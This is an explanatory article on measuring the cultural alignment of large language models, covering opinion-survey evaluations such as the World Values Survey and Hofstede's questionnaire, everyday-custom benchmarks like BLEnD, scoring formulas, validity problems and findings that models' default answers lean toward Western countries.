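# Evaluating the cultural alignment of large language models with opinion surveys and everyday-question benchmarks

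## What cultural alignment means and the two ways of testing it

The cultural alignment of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is how closely its answers or behaviour match what is common in a given culture. Researchers measure it in two main ways. In an opinion-survey evaluation, they give the model questions from a survey written for people and compare its answers with those of human respondents. In an everyday-question benchmark, they ask the model about customs and daily life in particular places and check its answers against those that people from those places accept.

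Religion in the United States can illustrate both ways of testing. The World Values Survey, an international poll on values and beliefs, asks respondents how important religion is in their lives. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in the data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, gives the American results for 2017. Of 2,596 respondents, 33.1% answered "very important", 23.7% "rather important", 22.7% "not very important" and 19.9% "not at all important". An everyday question might instead ask what American families commonly put up in the living room for Christmas, where "a decorated tree" is right and "a row of paper lanterns" is wrong.

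The survey item has no correct answer, only a distribution of people's responses. A model that always replies "very important" gives the most common American answer but agrees with only a third of Americans. The Christmas question has a gold label, an answer that the benchmark's creators count as correct, and a model's answer either matches it or doesn't.

Gold labels can also hide disagreement among the people who supplied the answers. For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked local people in 16 countries and regions everyday questions about food, family, holidays and other subjects, normally with five people answering each question. On average, the most popular answer got 3.16 votes out of five. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), which extends BLEnD to 33 datasets, notes that some of the questions have no objectively correct answer and that annotators could give several answers. So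 people disagree about customs as well as values. Survey researchers keep the proportion of people who gave each answer, while benchmark makers usually reduce the responses to a list of acceptable answers.

### Why people run these tests

One purpose of testing cultural alignment is to audit models for bias. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) point out in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that many large developers are American companies, and that they train their models mostly on English text and typically employ American workers to rate the answers. This gives some reason to expect American values in the output, even when the user writes in Danish. Researchers can check for this by comparing the output with survey data.

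A company choosing a model for a particular market has a more practical reason to test cultural alignment, since scores can vary widely by country and language. The models that Myung and colleagues tested in 2024 averaged 79.22% on questions about the United States in English and 12.18% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Those models are old now, but a single worldwide average of their scores would have been almost useless to a company planning a service in Ethiopia.

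Other researchers study whose views a model's advice reflects. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares advice from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with World Values Survey answers, on a scale where a higher number means more individualist. The advice was more individualist than local opinion by 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but less individualist by 0.43 for Japan. The paper attributes the Japanese result to traditional stereotypes in the training text. Another possible explanation is that the models gave both Nigeria and Japan much the same advice. Adding each gap to the local score puts the advice at about 3.8 for Nigeria and 3.6 for Japan, although the two populations are more than two points apart.

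### Sharing values, knowing customs, judging by norms

Researchers use the term "cultural alignment" in different ways. Some call a model aligned if it shares a population's values, so that its answers about religion, family or authority resemble theirs. Others require it to know the population's customs, such as what people eat at a wedding or how they greet a grandfather. A third group looks at whether it follows local norms when it recommends how to behave. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) draws roughly this contrast. It describes CulturalBench, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 45 regions, as a test of factual knowledge, and NormAd, a set of etiquette scenarios, as a test of whether models can apply such knowledge. It uses the World Values Survey as a source on values.

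Definitions of the first sense have become fairly exact. Rystrøm and colleagues define cultural alignment as how well a model reproduces the distribution of a group's values over a wide range of topics. For instance, abortion is far less contentious in Denmark than in the United States, but some Danes oppose it, and a model aligned with Denmark should reflect the proportion of Danes who do. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, use a more demanding definition that combines values and norms. The model has to match the distribution of a community's value-based judgments across many culturally sensitive situations.

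A model can be aligned in one of these senses and not in another. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) gives the hypothetical case of a model that endorses hierarchy in an abstract questionnaire and then writes a blunt email to a superior. It also cites Kharchenko and coauthors, who found that models recognise that countries differ in their values but seldom adjust their answers accordingly. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares the values that models state with the actions they choose, for 56 values in twelve countries. For GPT-4o-mini, most of the differences were small, but a few values, including "Independent" and "Choosing Own Goals", showed pronounced gaps.

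People are not consistent in this way either. Yao and colleagues asked more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to complete value questionnaires and respond to concrete situations. The questionnaires only weakly predicted which values participants prioritized in a given situation, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to the next. Even a perfect match with a population's survey answers would therefore not determine how a model should advise someone from that population about a quarrel with an uncle.

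*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) used 9,261 short scenarios from 75 countries to compare how often models recognise a norm with how often they act on it. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the country profile used in the study, Indonesians do not open gifts immediately. For each scenario, three fairly small models (8 to 27 billion parameters) both chose between two options and wrote free advice, which two other models graded. When the prompt named only the country, the models chose the documented behaviour in 75.6% to 87.3% of cases but recommended it in their advice in only 58.2% to 74.5%.

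Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate open-ended behaviour. The raw scores do, but much of the gap may come from the format, because guessing between two options scores 50% on average. On the crude assumption that a model guesses evenly when it doesn't know the answer, correcting for guessing lowers the multiple-choice scores to between 51% and 75%, about the same as the scores for open-ended advice.

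Two further results from the same experiment are stronger evidence that a model can be aligned in one sense but not the other. For 3,495 of the scenarios, the researchers also replaced the country with a relevant value, such as the importance of avoiding offence to others. The models then chose the right option in 81.6% to 94.1% of cases, but their free advice matched the custom in only 60.8% to 75.1%. After the same allowance for guessing, the gap is still more than ten points for two of the three models. It seems that a model can recognise which of two behaviours fits a value but still not suggest that behaviour when it isn't given the options.

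The other result is evidence that a model can keep its knowledge of a country's customs while advising people to break them. When the prompt named the country and added a false statement about its norm, the share of advice that matched the real norm fell to between 16.2% and 42.9%. The researchers then blocked the route inside the model by which the false statement influenced the answer. In a sample of scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share from 18.0% to 58.0%, almost exactly what the model reached when the prompt stated no norm.

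### Four framings of culture

Behind these differences lies an older disagreement about what culture is. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) argues that aligning a model with a culture is fundamentally unlike aligning it for accuracy or harm reduction, and that the usual frameworks cannot easily capture it. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, approach the problem by sorting existing benchmarks according to the idea of culture built into them. They distinguish four framings:

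- Culture as knowledge: facts, traditions and symbols that a model can recall or identify, such as foods and holidays.
- Culture as preference: moral, social or political attitudes that a group shares, which researchers usually take from surveys or from the pooled judgments of annotators.
- Culture as dynamics: something that people do in a particular situation, through language, stories and interaction, and do differently depending on who is present. (The paper's abstract uses the word "performance" for this one.)
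- Culture as bias: the stereotypes about groups that appear in a model's output, studied in order to reduce harm.

Opinion-survey evaluations belong under preference, and everyday-question benchmarks belong mainly under knowledge, where AlKhamissi and colleagues put both CulturalBench and BLEnD. They also list BLEnD under dynamics, partly because its makers gathered contemporary answers from local people. Its place under dynamics is debatable, since a one-word answer about a typical snack involves very little interaction.

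Norms are harder to place in this scheme. AlKhamissi and colleagues classify NormAd as a test of preference because its answers are based on pooled social judgments, whereas *Fluent but Foreign* treats it as a test of applied knowledge. Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by making norms a separate category alongside values, knowledge and language. This division seems more useful for interpreting test results, because stated values and recommended actions often differ.

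AlKhamissi and colleagues find that most prominent benchmarks rely on the knowledge and preference framings. They hand-picked the 20 benchmarks they examined and do not claim that the sample is statistically representative, so this finding is an informed impression of the field.

### The human surveys and the people behind them

An opinion-survey evaluation depends on the survey from which it borrows, and researchers return to the same few.

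The World Values Survey has collected data in more than 120 countries. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, included 64 countries (Religion Unplugged, *Examining The Countries That Are The Most (And Least) Religious*, 2023). The Integrated Values Surveys combine its data with those of the European Values Study, a similar project. Our World in Data uses the merged data for its figures on the importance of religion.

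Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, runs the Global Attitudes surveys on politics, religion and social questions. One report on religion (Pew Research Center, 2025) drew on nationally representative surveys of 41,503 adults outside the United States, interviewed mostly by telephone or face to face, depending on the country. The European Social Survey has questioned people across Europe roughly every two years since 2002 and includes a short questionnaire on basic human values.

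The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede designed the Values Survey Module to place countries on numerical dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism and power distance (the extent to which people accept that power is unequal). Researchers put the survey's questions to a model, compute its scores on the same dimensions and compare them with Hofstede's published country scores.

Two good surveys of the same country can produce different figures. In Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World*, 38% of Americans call religion very important in their lives, about five points more than in the World Values Survey. Pew collected its answers about six years later and worded the question slightly differently. A model's measured distance from "American values" therefore depends partly on which survey the researcher uses.

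A model's reference population is the group of human respondents with whom researchers compare it. Researchers usually group respondents by country and treat each country as a culture, so "Japanese culture" means, in practice, the pooled answers of people who live in Japan. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, reviewed 105 benchmarks and found that region was the most common way to define the group, at 37.9%, followed by language at 28.9%.

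Treating nations as cultures has some justification. Pew Research Center found that 82% of Hindus in India call religion very important, compared with 24% of Hindus in the United States, so country captures differences that religion alone does not. But groups within a country also differ. In the same survey, 55% of American Christians call religion very important, compared with 38% of all Americans. AlKhamissi and colleagues are among those who object to equating nations with cultures, and some researchers don't rely on nationality alone. BLEnD has separate data for West Java, Assam and northern Nigeria, and Yao and colleagues screened their participants on ethnicity, language, family background and length of residence as well as nationality.

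For any group, a researcher also has to decide whether the model should match the majority opinion or the full distribution of opinions. Wu and colleagues classify 97.1% of the datasets in their review as majority-focused. The choice affects how well aligned a model appears. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that models can match the majority's choice between a cultural norm and a personal preference but capture the distribution of human answers poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.24. The people in its five-country study agreed least when judging situations from their own culture.

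### Reliability and construct validity

Two ideas from measurement theory help in judging these scores. Reliability means that repeated or slightly reworded measurements give the same result, and construct validity means that a score measures what it is named after.

Suppose someone measures a woman's height five times with a steel tape and gets 172 cm each time. The measurement is reliable. If they record it as her "athletic ability", it is just as reliable but nearly useless, because height is not athletic ability. Now suppose they use an elastic tape and get 165, 178 and 170 cm. Even if they correctly record these readings as height, each one depends largely on how hard they pulled the tape. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity but not sufficient.

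Both failures can occur with language models. A model that answers "very important" to the religion item every time is perfectly reliable, but it may do so because it favours whichever option comes first, in which case the score doesn't measure attitudes to religion. Models can also give inconsistent answers. Rystrøm and colleagues asked models about the same set of topics more than once and measured the correlation between their stances, where 1 means identical stances and 0 means randomness. Repeated resampling of the human survey answers gave values between 0.66 and 0.84. The models scored lower in every language tested, most clearly outside English.

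Construct validity is harder to establish because no single number measures it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break it into several questions. Content validity, for example, is whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the phenomenon. A benchmark of "cultural knowledge" that consisted mostly of questions about food would have low content validity. Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles real use. This is a problem for opinion surveys, since few people ask a chatbot to tick a box between "very important" and "not at all important". Convergent validity is whether tests of similar things agree. If a model did well on questions about Japanese customs but badly on matching Japanese survey answers, that would not by itself discredit either test, but it would be a reason to specify which sense of "cultural alignment" each score refers to.

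Benchmark makers often don't answer these questions. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks on many subjects and found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. About half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

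## Giving an opinion survey to a model and scoring its answers

To evaluate a model with an opinion survey, a researcher chooses questions, words a prompt, obtains answers, deals with refusals and compares the results with a reference population. There is no standard way of doing this. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tabulated 25 studies, and few used the same combination of survey, answering method and score.

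### Choosing the questions

Several studies take their questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They combined 2,203 multiple-choice questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. For each question, they calculated the proportion of respondents in each country who chose each option.

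The researchers had a language model sort the questions by topic, and most fell under "politics and policy" or "regions and countries". Some are hard to apply to a language model, which has no country. For example, one question asks whether the economic problems of countries like Greece and Italy threaten the respondent's own country.

Two scores on GlobalOpinionQA may also come from different questions. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses 560 of the Pew questions in one test. It leaves out the World Values Survey questions because its method builds imaginary respondents from that survey's data and might just reproduce its answers. Another test in the paper uses 331 two-option questions and 638 four-option questions whose answers it merges into two halves, so its scores are not comparable with other GlobalOpinionQA results.

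Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used 47 questions from the 2023–24 wave of the European Social Survey, which covers 50,116 people in 30 countries. They avoided the World Values Survey, partly because models have probably been trained on its questions and published results. Using the European Social Survey reduces the risk of memorisation but can't remove it, since it has also published results for two decades.

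Some survey questions make little sense for a machine. For example, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) includes questions about the respondent's health and pride in their country. Libovický dropped questions about income, health and personal experience, and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life" so that models would refuse less often. However, this means that the model and the human respondents answer slightly different questions.

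### Wording the prompt

A prompt can address the model in the second person, as if it were a respondent. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) told models "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", and tried nine variants such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen". They then used cultural prompting, telling the model to answer as a person from a named culture. For Thailand, for example, they added that the average human being was born in Thailand and lives there. Durmus and colleagues used the third person, asking how someone from a given country would answer.

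A model gives its default answer when the prompt names no country. Naming one makes the task closer to prediction, whichever grammatical person the prompt uses. A historian of Russia who disagrees with most Russians could still predict their answers well. Likewise, a model that scores highly under cultural prompting may be able to predict a population's opinions without expressing them by default.

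A model told to answer as the "average" Thai can reasonably give the same answer every time, even if Thais are divided on the question. If the researcher then compares these answers with the full distribution of Thai opinion, the model gets a lower score for following the instruction.

Rystrøm and colleagues did not name a nationality in their prompts because real users seldom do. They asked the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, and used the prompt's language as a proxy for culture, treating a prompt in Danish as coming from a Dane. This proxy works less well for languages that several countries share, which is partly why Tao and colleagues used only English.

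Researchers also have to choose how to translate the questions. Durmus and colleagues had the model translate them into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers rated samples of the translations 4.62 to 4.88 out of 5 on average. For Libovický's German and Czech prompts, native speakers corrected machine translations while consulting the official World Values Survey versions, which keeps the wording closer to what respondents heard.

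### Obtaining an answer

There are four common ways to get an answer:

- **Option probabilities.** A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Durmus and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's reply themselves, up to the point where the letter of an option should come, and recorded the probability of each letter. This gives a whole distribution from one prompt.
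- **One forced choice.** The researcher tells the model to return only a number or an option, and sets the temperature (the amount of randomness in its output) to zero, so that it nearly always gives its most probable answer. Tao and colleagues did this for each of their ten wordings.
- **Many samples.** The researcher leaves some randomness in and asks repeatedly. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times and kept the most frequent answer.
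- **Free text classified afterwards.** The model answers in its own words and the researcher assigns the reply to a category. Rystrøm and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo label each imagined respondent as for, against or neither.

In 22 of the 25 studies in Libovický's table, the model had to give a category or a score. Five read the model's probabilities, and seven drew one random sample, which is very little evidence because the model might answer differently the next time.

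A model's answer probabilities measure something different from the percentages of a population that choose each answer. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 95%, it is 95% likely to choose that option, but it does not necessarily estimate that 95% of people agree. Durmus and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback tend to spread probability less evenly over the options than models without this training.

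Classifying replies also introduces errors. Wightman and colleagues used simple rules to convert free text into points on the survey's scale. They checked 127 of the harder replies by hand and found that the rules had classified 97.6% of them correctly. Rystrøm and colleagues collected 300 responses for each model and language, but between 111 and 299 remained after they removed those in the wrong format or language.

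### Handling refusals

Models refuse some questions more than others, so leaving out the refusals changes what the survey covers. In Tao and colleagues' study, only GPT-3.5-turbo refused under cultural prompting, and only when asked whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. For Libya, it refused to answer all ten wordings of the homosexuality question, so the researchers could not calculate a position for that country.

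The method needs an answer to every question. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated it with twelve models in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* and could not place two of them, because Llama3.1-8B always refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B refused to answer the one on national pride.

Wightman and colleagues found that models refused between 0.8% and 20.8% of the time, depending on the model. To compare the models fairly, they dropped eight questions that at least one model hadn't answered, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. Dropping them lowered GPT-5.5's overall alignment score from 0.607 to 0.581 but left Claude Opus 4.7's almost unchanged. Researchers who read option probabilities avoid missing answers because they begin the answer for the model, but they can't tell whether it would have refused.

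### Comparing answers with a population

Human survey samples often contain too many people of one age or education level, so organisers supply weights to correct for this. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, applies these weights before calculating the share of people who chose each option. The formula for GlobalOpinionQA instead divides the number of respondents who chose an option by the number who answered.

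GlobalOpinionQA's score compares two distributions for each question: P, the proportions of people who chose each option, and Q, the model's probabilities for the same options. It uses their average, M:

M = ½(P + Q)

JS divergence = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M)

similarity = 1 − √(JS divergence), averaged over all questions

JS stands for Jensen-Shannon, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. KL(P‖M) is the sum, over all options, of P·log₂(P/M). KL(P‖Q) would be infinite whenever the model never chose an option that some people chose. Comparing P and Q each with M avoids this. With base-2 logarithms, the JS divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

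Durmus and colleagues define similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon *distance*, which is the square root of the divergence. *CultureBank* (2024), which reuses their method, writes out the root. *Mind the Gap* and *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) use the divergence without the root. Researchers abbreviate both measures as "JSD", so readers can easily mix them up. Their values differ, and a divergence of 0.04, for example, is a distance of 0.20.

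Wightman and colleagues compare the model with one person at a time. If a person gives answer a, the model gives answer b and the question has R options, then

agreement = 1 − |a − b| / R

Agreement is averaged over questions and then over the people in a group. The largest possible gap on a four-option question is three steps, and this is divided by four, so agreement can't fall below 0.25. On a two-option question the minimum is 0.5, so scores from surveys with different numbers of options are not directly comparable.

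Suppose that 40% of people choose option 1 on a four-option question, 30% option 2, 20% option 3 and 10% option 4. Their mean answer is 2.0. If a model always picks option 2, M, the average of the two distributions, is 20%, 65%, 10% and 5%. The two KL terms are 0.365 and 0.621, and their average is a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.49. The model's answer matches 30% of people exactly, is one step away from 60% and is two steps away from 10%. The average gap is 0.8 steps, so the agreement score is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.80.

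The table also includes a model that chooses each of the four options equally often and one that reproduces the human percentages exactly. For these two, agreement is the average over all of each model's answers.

| Model's answers | Gap between means | JS divergence | GlobalOpinionQA similarity | Agreement per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always option 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Evenly spread | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
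| Same percentages as the people | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

A small gap between means is evidence that the model's average answer is close to the population's, but not that the model reflects disagreement, because a model that never varies its answer can have a gap of zero. High GlobalOpinionQA similarity is evidence that the model reproduces the spread of opinion, but the formula ignores the order of the options, so confusing "very important" with "rather important" lowers the score as much as confusing it with "not at all important". Some studies in Libovický's table instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move for the two distributions to match.

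Agreement per person measures how close the model's answer is to what a randomly chosen member of the group would say. The best strategy is to give the middle person's answer every time, so a model that always picks option 2 beats a perfect copy of the population. The copy would still lose if only its most frequent answer counted, as in Wightman and colleagues' method, because it would be treated as always picking option 1 and score 0.75. The score suits their purpose of finding whose opinions are nearest to a model's usual answer, but it can't show that a model represents a divided public.

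All these scores treat each question separately, but people's answers to different questions are correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický also calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated conversations for models. He then measures the distance between the two tables of correlations. With one setup, a Mistral model's average answers were about as close to American ones as another Western country's were, but its distance on this measure was 1.62, while the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

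### Correlating opinions across topics

Rystrøm and colleagues reduce each topic to a value polarity score, the proportion of people in favour. For survey data, this is the weighted share of respondents on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint. For a model, it is the share of imagined respondents labelled "for" among those labelled "for" or "against". They then rank the topics by support, once for the population and once for the model, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, the formula is

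ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of topics and d is the difference between a topic's two ranks.

A high correlation is evidence that the model and the population favour the same things relative to other things, but their levels of support can still be far apart. If 70%, 50% and 30% of a population support three policies, and the model's figures are 95%, 90% and 85%, the correlation is 1. Most pairs of countries in the study also have correlations between 0.7 and 0.95, although the researchers calculated these from the scores rather than the ranks. A model might therefore correlate well with Denmark merely by favouring what is popular almost everywhere, so it is more useful to test whether it correlates better with Denmark than with other countries.

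### Placing a model on the Inglehart-Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised national values on a two-dimensional map. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and subjective well-being. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. The map is based on ten survey items: happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride and two short indices of priorities.

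Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map from 393,536 individual responses in the Integrated Values Surveys. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of answers that capture the most variation between people, and then rotated the two main components to make them easier to interpret. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, write out the steps for adding a model:

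1. For each item, subtract the human mean from the model's answer and divide by the human standard deviation.
2. Multiply the ten results by the weights from the human data and add them up, once for each component. This gives PC1 and PC2.
3. Rescale: x = 1.81·PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61·PC2 − 0.01.
4. Average the positions over the different prompt wordings.
5. Measure the straight-line distance to each country: d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

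A model that gave the average human answer to all ten items would land at (0.38, −0.01). A short distance between a model and a country is evidence that the model's answers resemble that country's average on these two dimensions. It is only weak evidence of broader similarity, because the two components explain only 39% of the variation in people's answers. Two respondents who disagree about abortion and God can still land on the same point if their other answers offset the difference.

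### Calculating Hofstede's dimension scores

Hofstede's questionnaire has 24 questions on values, four for each of six dimensions. The item weights that Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, list for the 2013 version give these formulas for two of the dimensions:

individualism = 35·(m4 − m1) + 35·(m9 − m6) + C

power distance = 35·(m7 − m2) + 25·(m20 − m23) + C

Each m is a country's mean answer to the question with that number, and C is a constant that shifts every country's score by the same amount. For individualism, the questions ask how important job security (4), time for personal life (1), a job that family and friends respect (9) and interesting work (6) would be in an ideal job. Answers run from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"), so a country scores higher if its people value personal time and interesting work more than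 job security and a job that family and friends respect.

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, gave this questionnaire to ten models. They asked each model to play an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages, and averaged three calls. They first measured the difference between a model's scores and the published scores for the country. However, the models gave moderate answers whichever country they were playing, so countries near the global average, such as India, appeared well aligned by accident. The researchers therefore introduced a deviation ratio:

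deviation ratio = country's distance from the global average / model's distance from the country

A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers are closer to the country's than the global average is. The ratio corrects for a model matching a country only because that country is near the average, but it makes high scores easier to get for unusual countries. If a country is 30 points from the average and the model misses it by 15, the ratio is 2. If a country is 5 points from the average and the model misses it by only 5, the ratio is 1.

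### Weaknesses the surveys have with people

Even a perfect procedure for questioning models would not fix problems in the surveys themselves, such as translation. The organisers of the World Values Survey have a master questionnaire translated into local languages and tested before use. Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013* page has looser standards and publishes translations sent in by researchers "without quality control".

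People in different countries may also use the same scale differently. If respondents in one country tend to choose "strongly agree" while those in another prefer moderate options, their answers will differ even where their opinions don't. A model that answers near the middle of the scale will then seem better aligned with the second country. Wightman and colleagues found that such differences in scale use didn't explain their main results. However, they thought the differences could affect the patterns for Claude Opus 4.7 and a large Mistral model, which both tend to answer at the midpoint.

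Measurement invariance is the requirement that survey questions measure the same thing in every country. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods, who found that value scales from the World Values Survey fail this requirement outside advanced post-industrial democracies. So the distance between a model's answers and those of people in Sweden is probably easier to interpret than the distance between the same model's answers and those of people in Jordan. Wightman and colleagues also cite studies that found better results for the European Social Survey's short values questionnaire.

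Hofstede's data come from a narrower sample. His 1980 study used employees of a single American company, IBM, who were mostly well-educated, well-paid male office workers. People with similar jobs in different countries are easier to compare, but it is doubtful how well they represent their nations. The reference scores have also changed. According to The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* page, the latest update, in October 2023, revised the scores for individualism and long-term orientation, so two studies that both cite "Hofstede's scores" may use different numbers.

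More seriously, the current questionnaire doesn't reproduce the published scores even when people answer it. Gerlach and Eriksson gave three of its scales to 22,863 people in 57 countries. The correlations with the published country scores were 0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence. The four questions in each scale also didn't vary together across countries. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.04, −0.71 and 0.31 respectively, while researchers usually want at least 0.70.

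Hofstede had answered similar criticism earlier by suggesting that poorly matched samples were to blame. Gerlach and Eriksson therefore repeated the analysis with only female students aged 18 to 28, and consistency was still poor. Most of their participants were students, which might account for part of the mismatch with the published scores. Still, a model's failure to match Japan's official score is weak evidence of misalignment if thousands of Japanese respondents wouldn't necessarily match it either.

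### Scoring one model on a scale for countries

Hofstede's dimensions compare countries, not individuals. McSweeney (2013) quotes Hofstede and his co-author Michael Minkov, who call the dimensions "meaningless as descriptors of individuals" because answers to the underlying questions correlate across nations but not across people. For example, countries where many people want free time might also have many people who want interesting work, even if the individuals who want one are no more likely to want the other. Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, criticise researchers for assuming that the national pattern holds for individuals.

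A model that completes the questionnaire once is like a single respondent, so by Hofstede's own rule its "individualism score" has no clear meaning. The scoring formula is also unsuitable for one respondent, and the questionnaire's manual recommends at least 50 per country. If one of 50 people moves one step on the question about job security, the country's individualism score changes by 0.7 points, whereas the same move by a single model changes its score by 35.

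Asking the same model 50 times doesn't solve this, because repeated answers from one model are not the answers of 50 different people. At a temperature of zero, they will be nearly identical.

Sukiennik and colleagues ask the model to play an average person from each country, which is easier to defend if one treats the answers as estimates of national means. But a national mean might be 2.4, and a model that must choose a whole number can get no closer than 2. Rounding can move each answer by up to half a step, which changes the score by 17.5 points when the question has a weight of 35. Individualism is scored from four such questions, so even if the model's estimates were exact, rounding could put the score off by up to 70 points, on a scale where most countries fall between 0 and 100. Letting the model answer with decimals would avoid this.

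Comparing differences between countries would also follow the rule more closely. Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* page explains that new scores may not fit into the existing set without enough reference countries. By the same logic, a researcher could check whether the gap between a model's "Japanese" and "American" scores resembles the published gap. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the constant C.

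The Inglehart-Welzel map is more suitable for a single respondent, at least in Tao and colleagues' version, because they derived its dimensions from individual answers. Anyone who answers the ten questions has a position on it. Nguyen and Ahmad instead derived the dimensions from the averages of 88 countries, then applied the same rescaling formula. Country averages vary less than individuals do, so one respondent may fall further from the centre on Nguyen and Ahmad's map, and coordinates from the two studies are not strictly interchangeable.

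## What survey studies have found about models' values

Most survey studies have found that models' default answers are closest to those of people in Western countries. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues found that one Anthropic model's answers on GlobalOpinionQA most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, the model was also much more one-sided than people are. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians surveyed chose that answer.

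Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the Inglehart-Welzel map and found them nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, but they differed on the axis between traditional and secular values. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o gave more secular answers, GPT-4-turbo gave more traditional ones, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average.

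### Naming a country in the prompt

Tao and colleagues also tested cultural prompting for 107 countries and territories. It moved GPT-4o's answers closer to local values for 71.0% of them, GPT-4's for 77.6% and GPT-4-turbo's for 81.3%. Across the five models, it left the match unchanged or made it worse for 19% to 29% of countries. GPT-4o's average distance from local values fell from 2.42 to 1.57, still roughly the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

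The average combines large changes in both directions. With cultural prompting, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Some increase is unsurprising for Finland, because the model already matched it almost perfectly and nearly any change would move it further away. That doesn't explain why the distance from Taiwan, which was already 2.40, rose to 3.94.

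Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country made their model's answers more similar to that country's overall, but could also produce stereotypes. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians call it unacceptable, the same share as in the United States. By default, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave that option 73.9% and "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose "morally acceptable".

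### Which countries newer models match

Sukiennik and colleagues tested five American and five Chinese models on Hofstede's questionnaire. They reported a deviation ratio for each of 20 countries, with a ratio below 1 meaning that the models represented the country less accurately than the global average would have. Fifteen countries scored below 1, and Bangladesh had the lowest ratio, at 0.59. The models did much better than the global average only for the United States, which scored 1.99. Germany had the next highest ratio, at 1.13.

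In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) made a similar comparison with 144 World Values Survey questions and eight models, including GPT-5. They asked each model to state the percentage of people who would choose each option, then scored its answers with a version of the Wasserstein distance in which 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt.

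However, the average of all countries' answers was closer to Chilean opinion than DeepSeek-R1's answers were, so the model's high score for Chile is poor evidence that it represents Chileans in particular. The average was also closer than the model to opinion in most other countries. But DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did, and it matched some other developed countries better.

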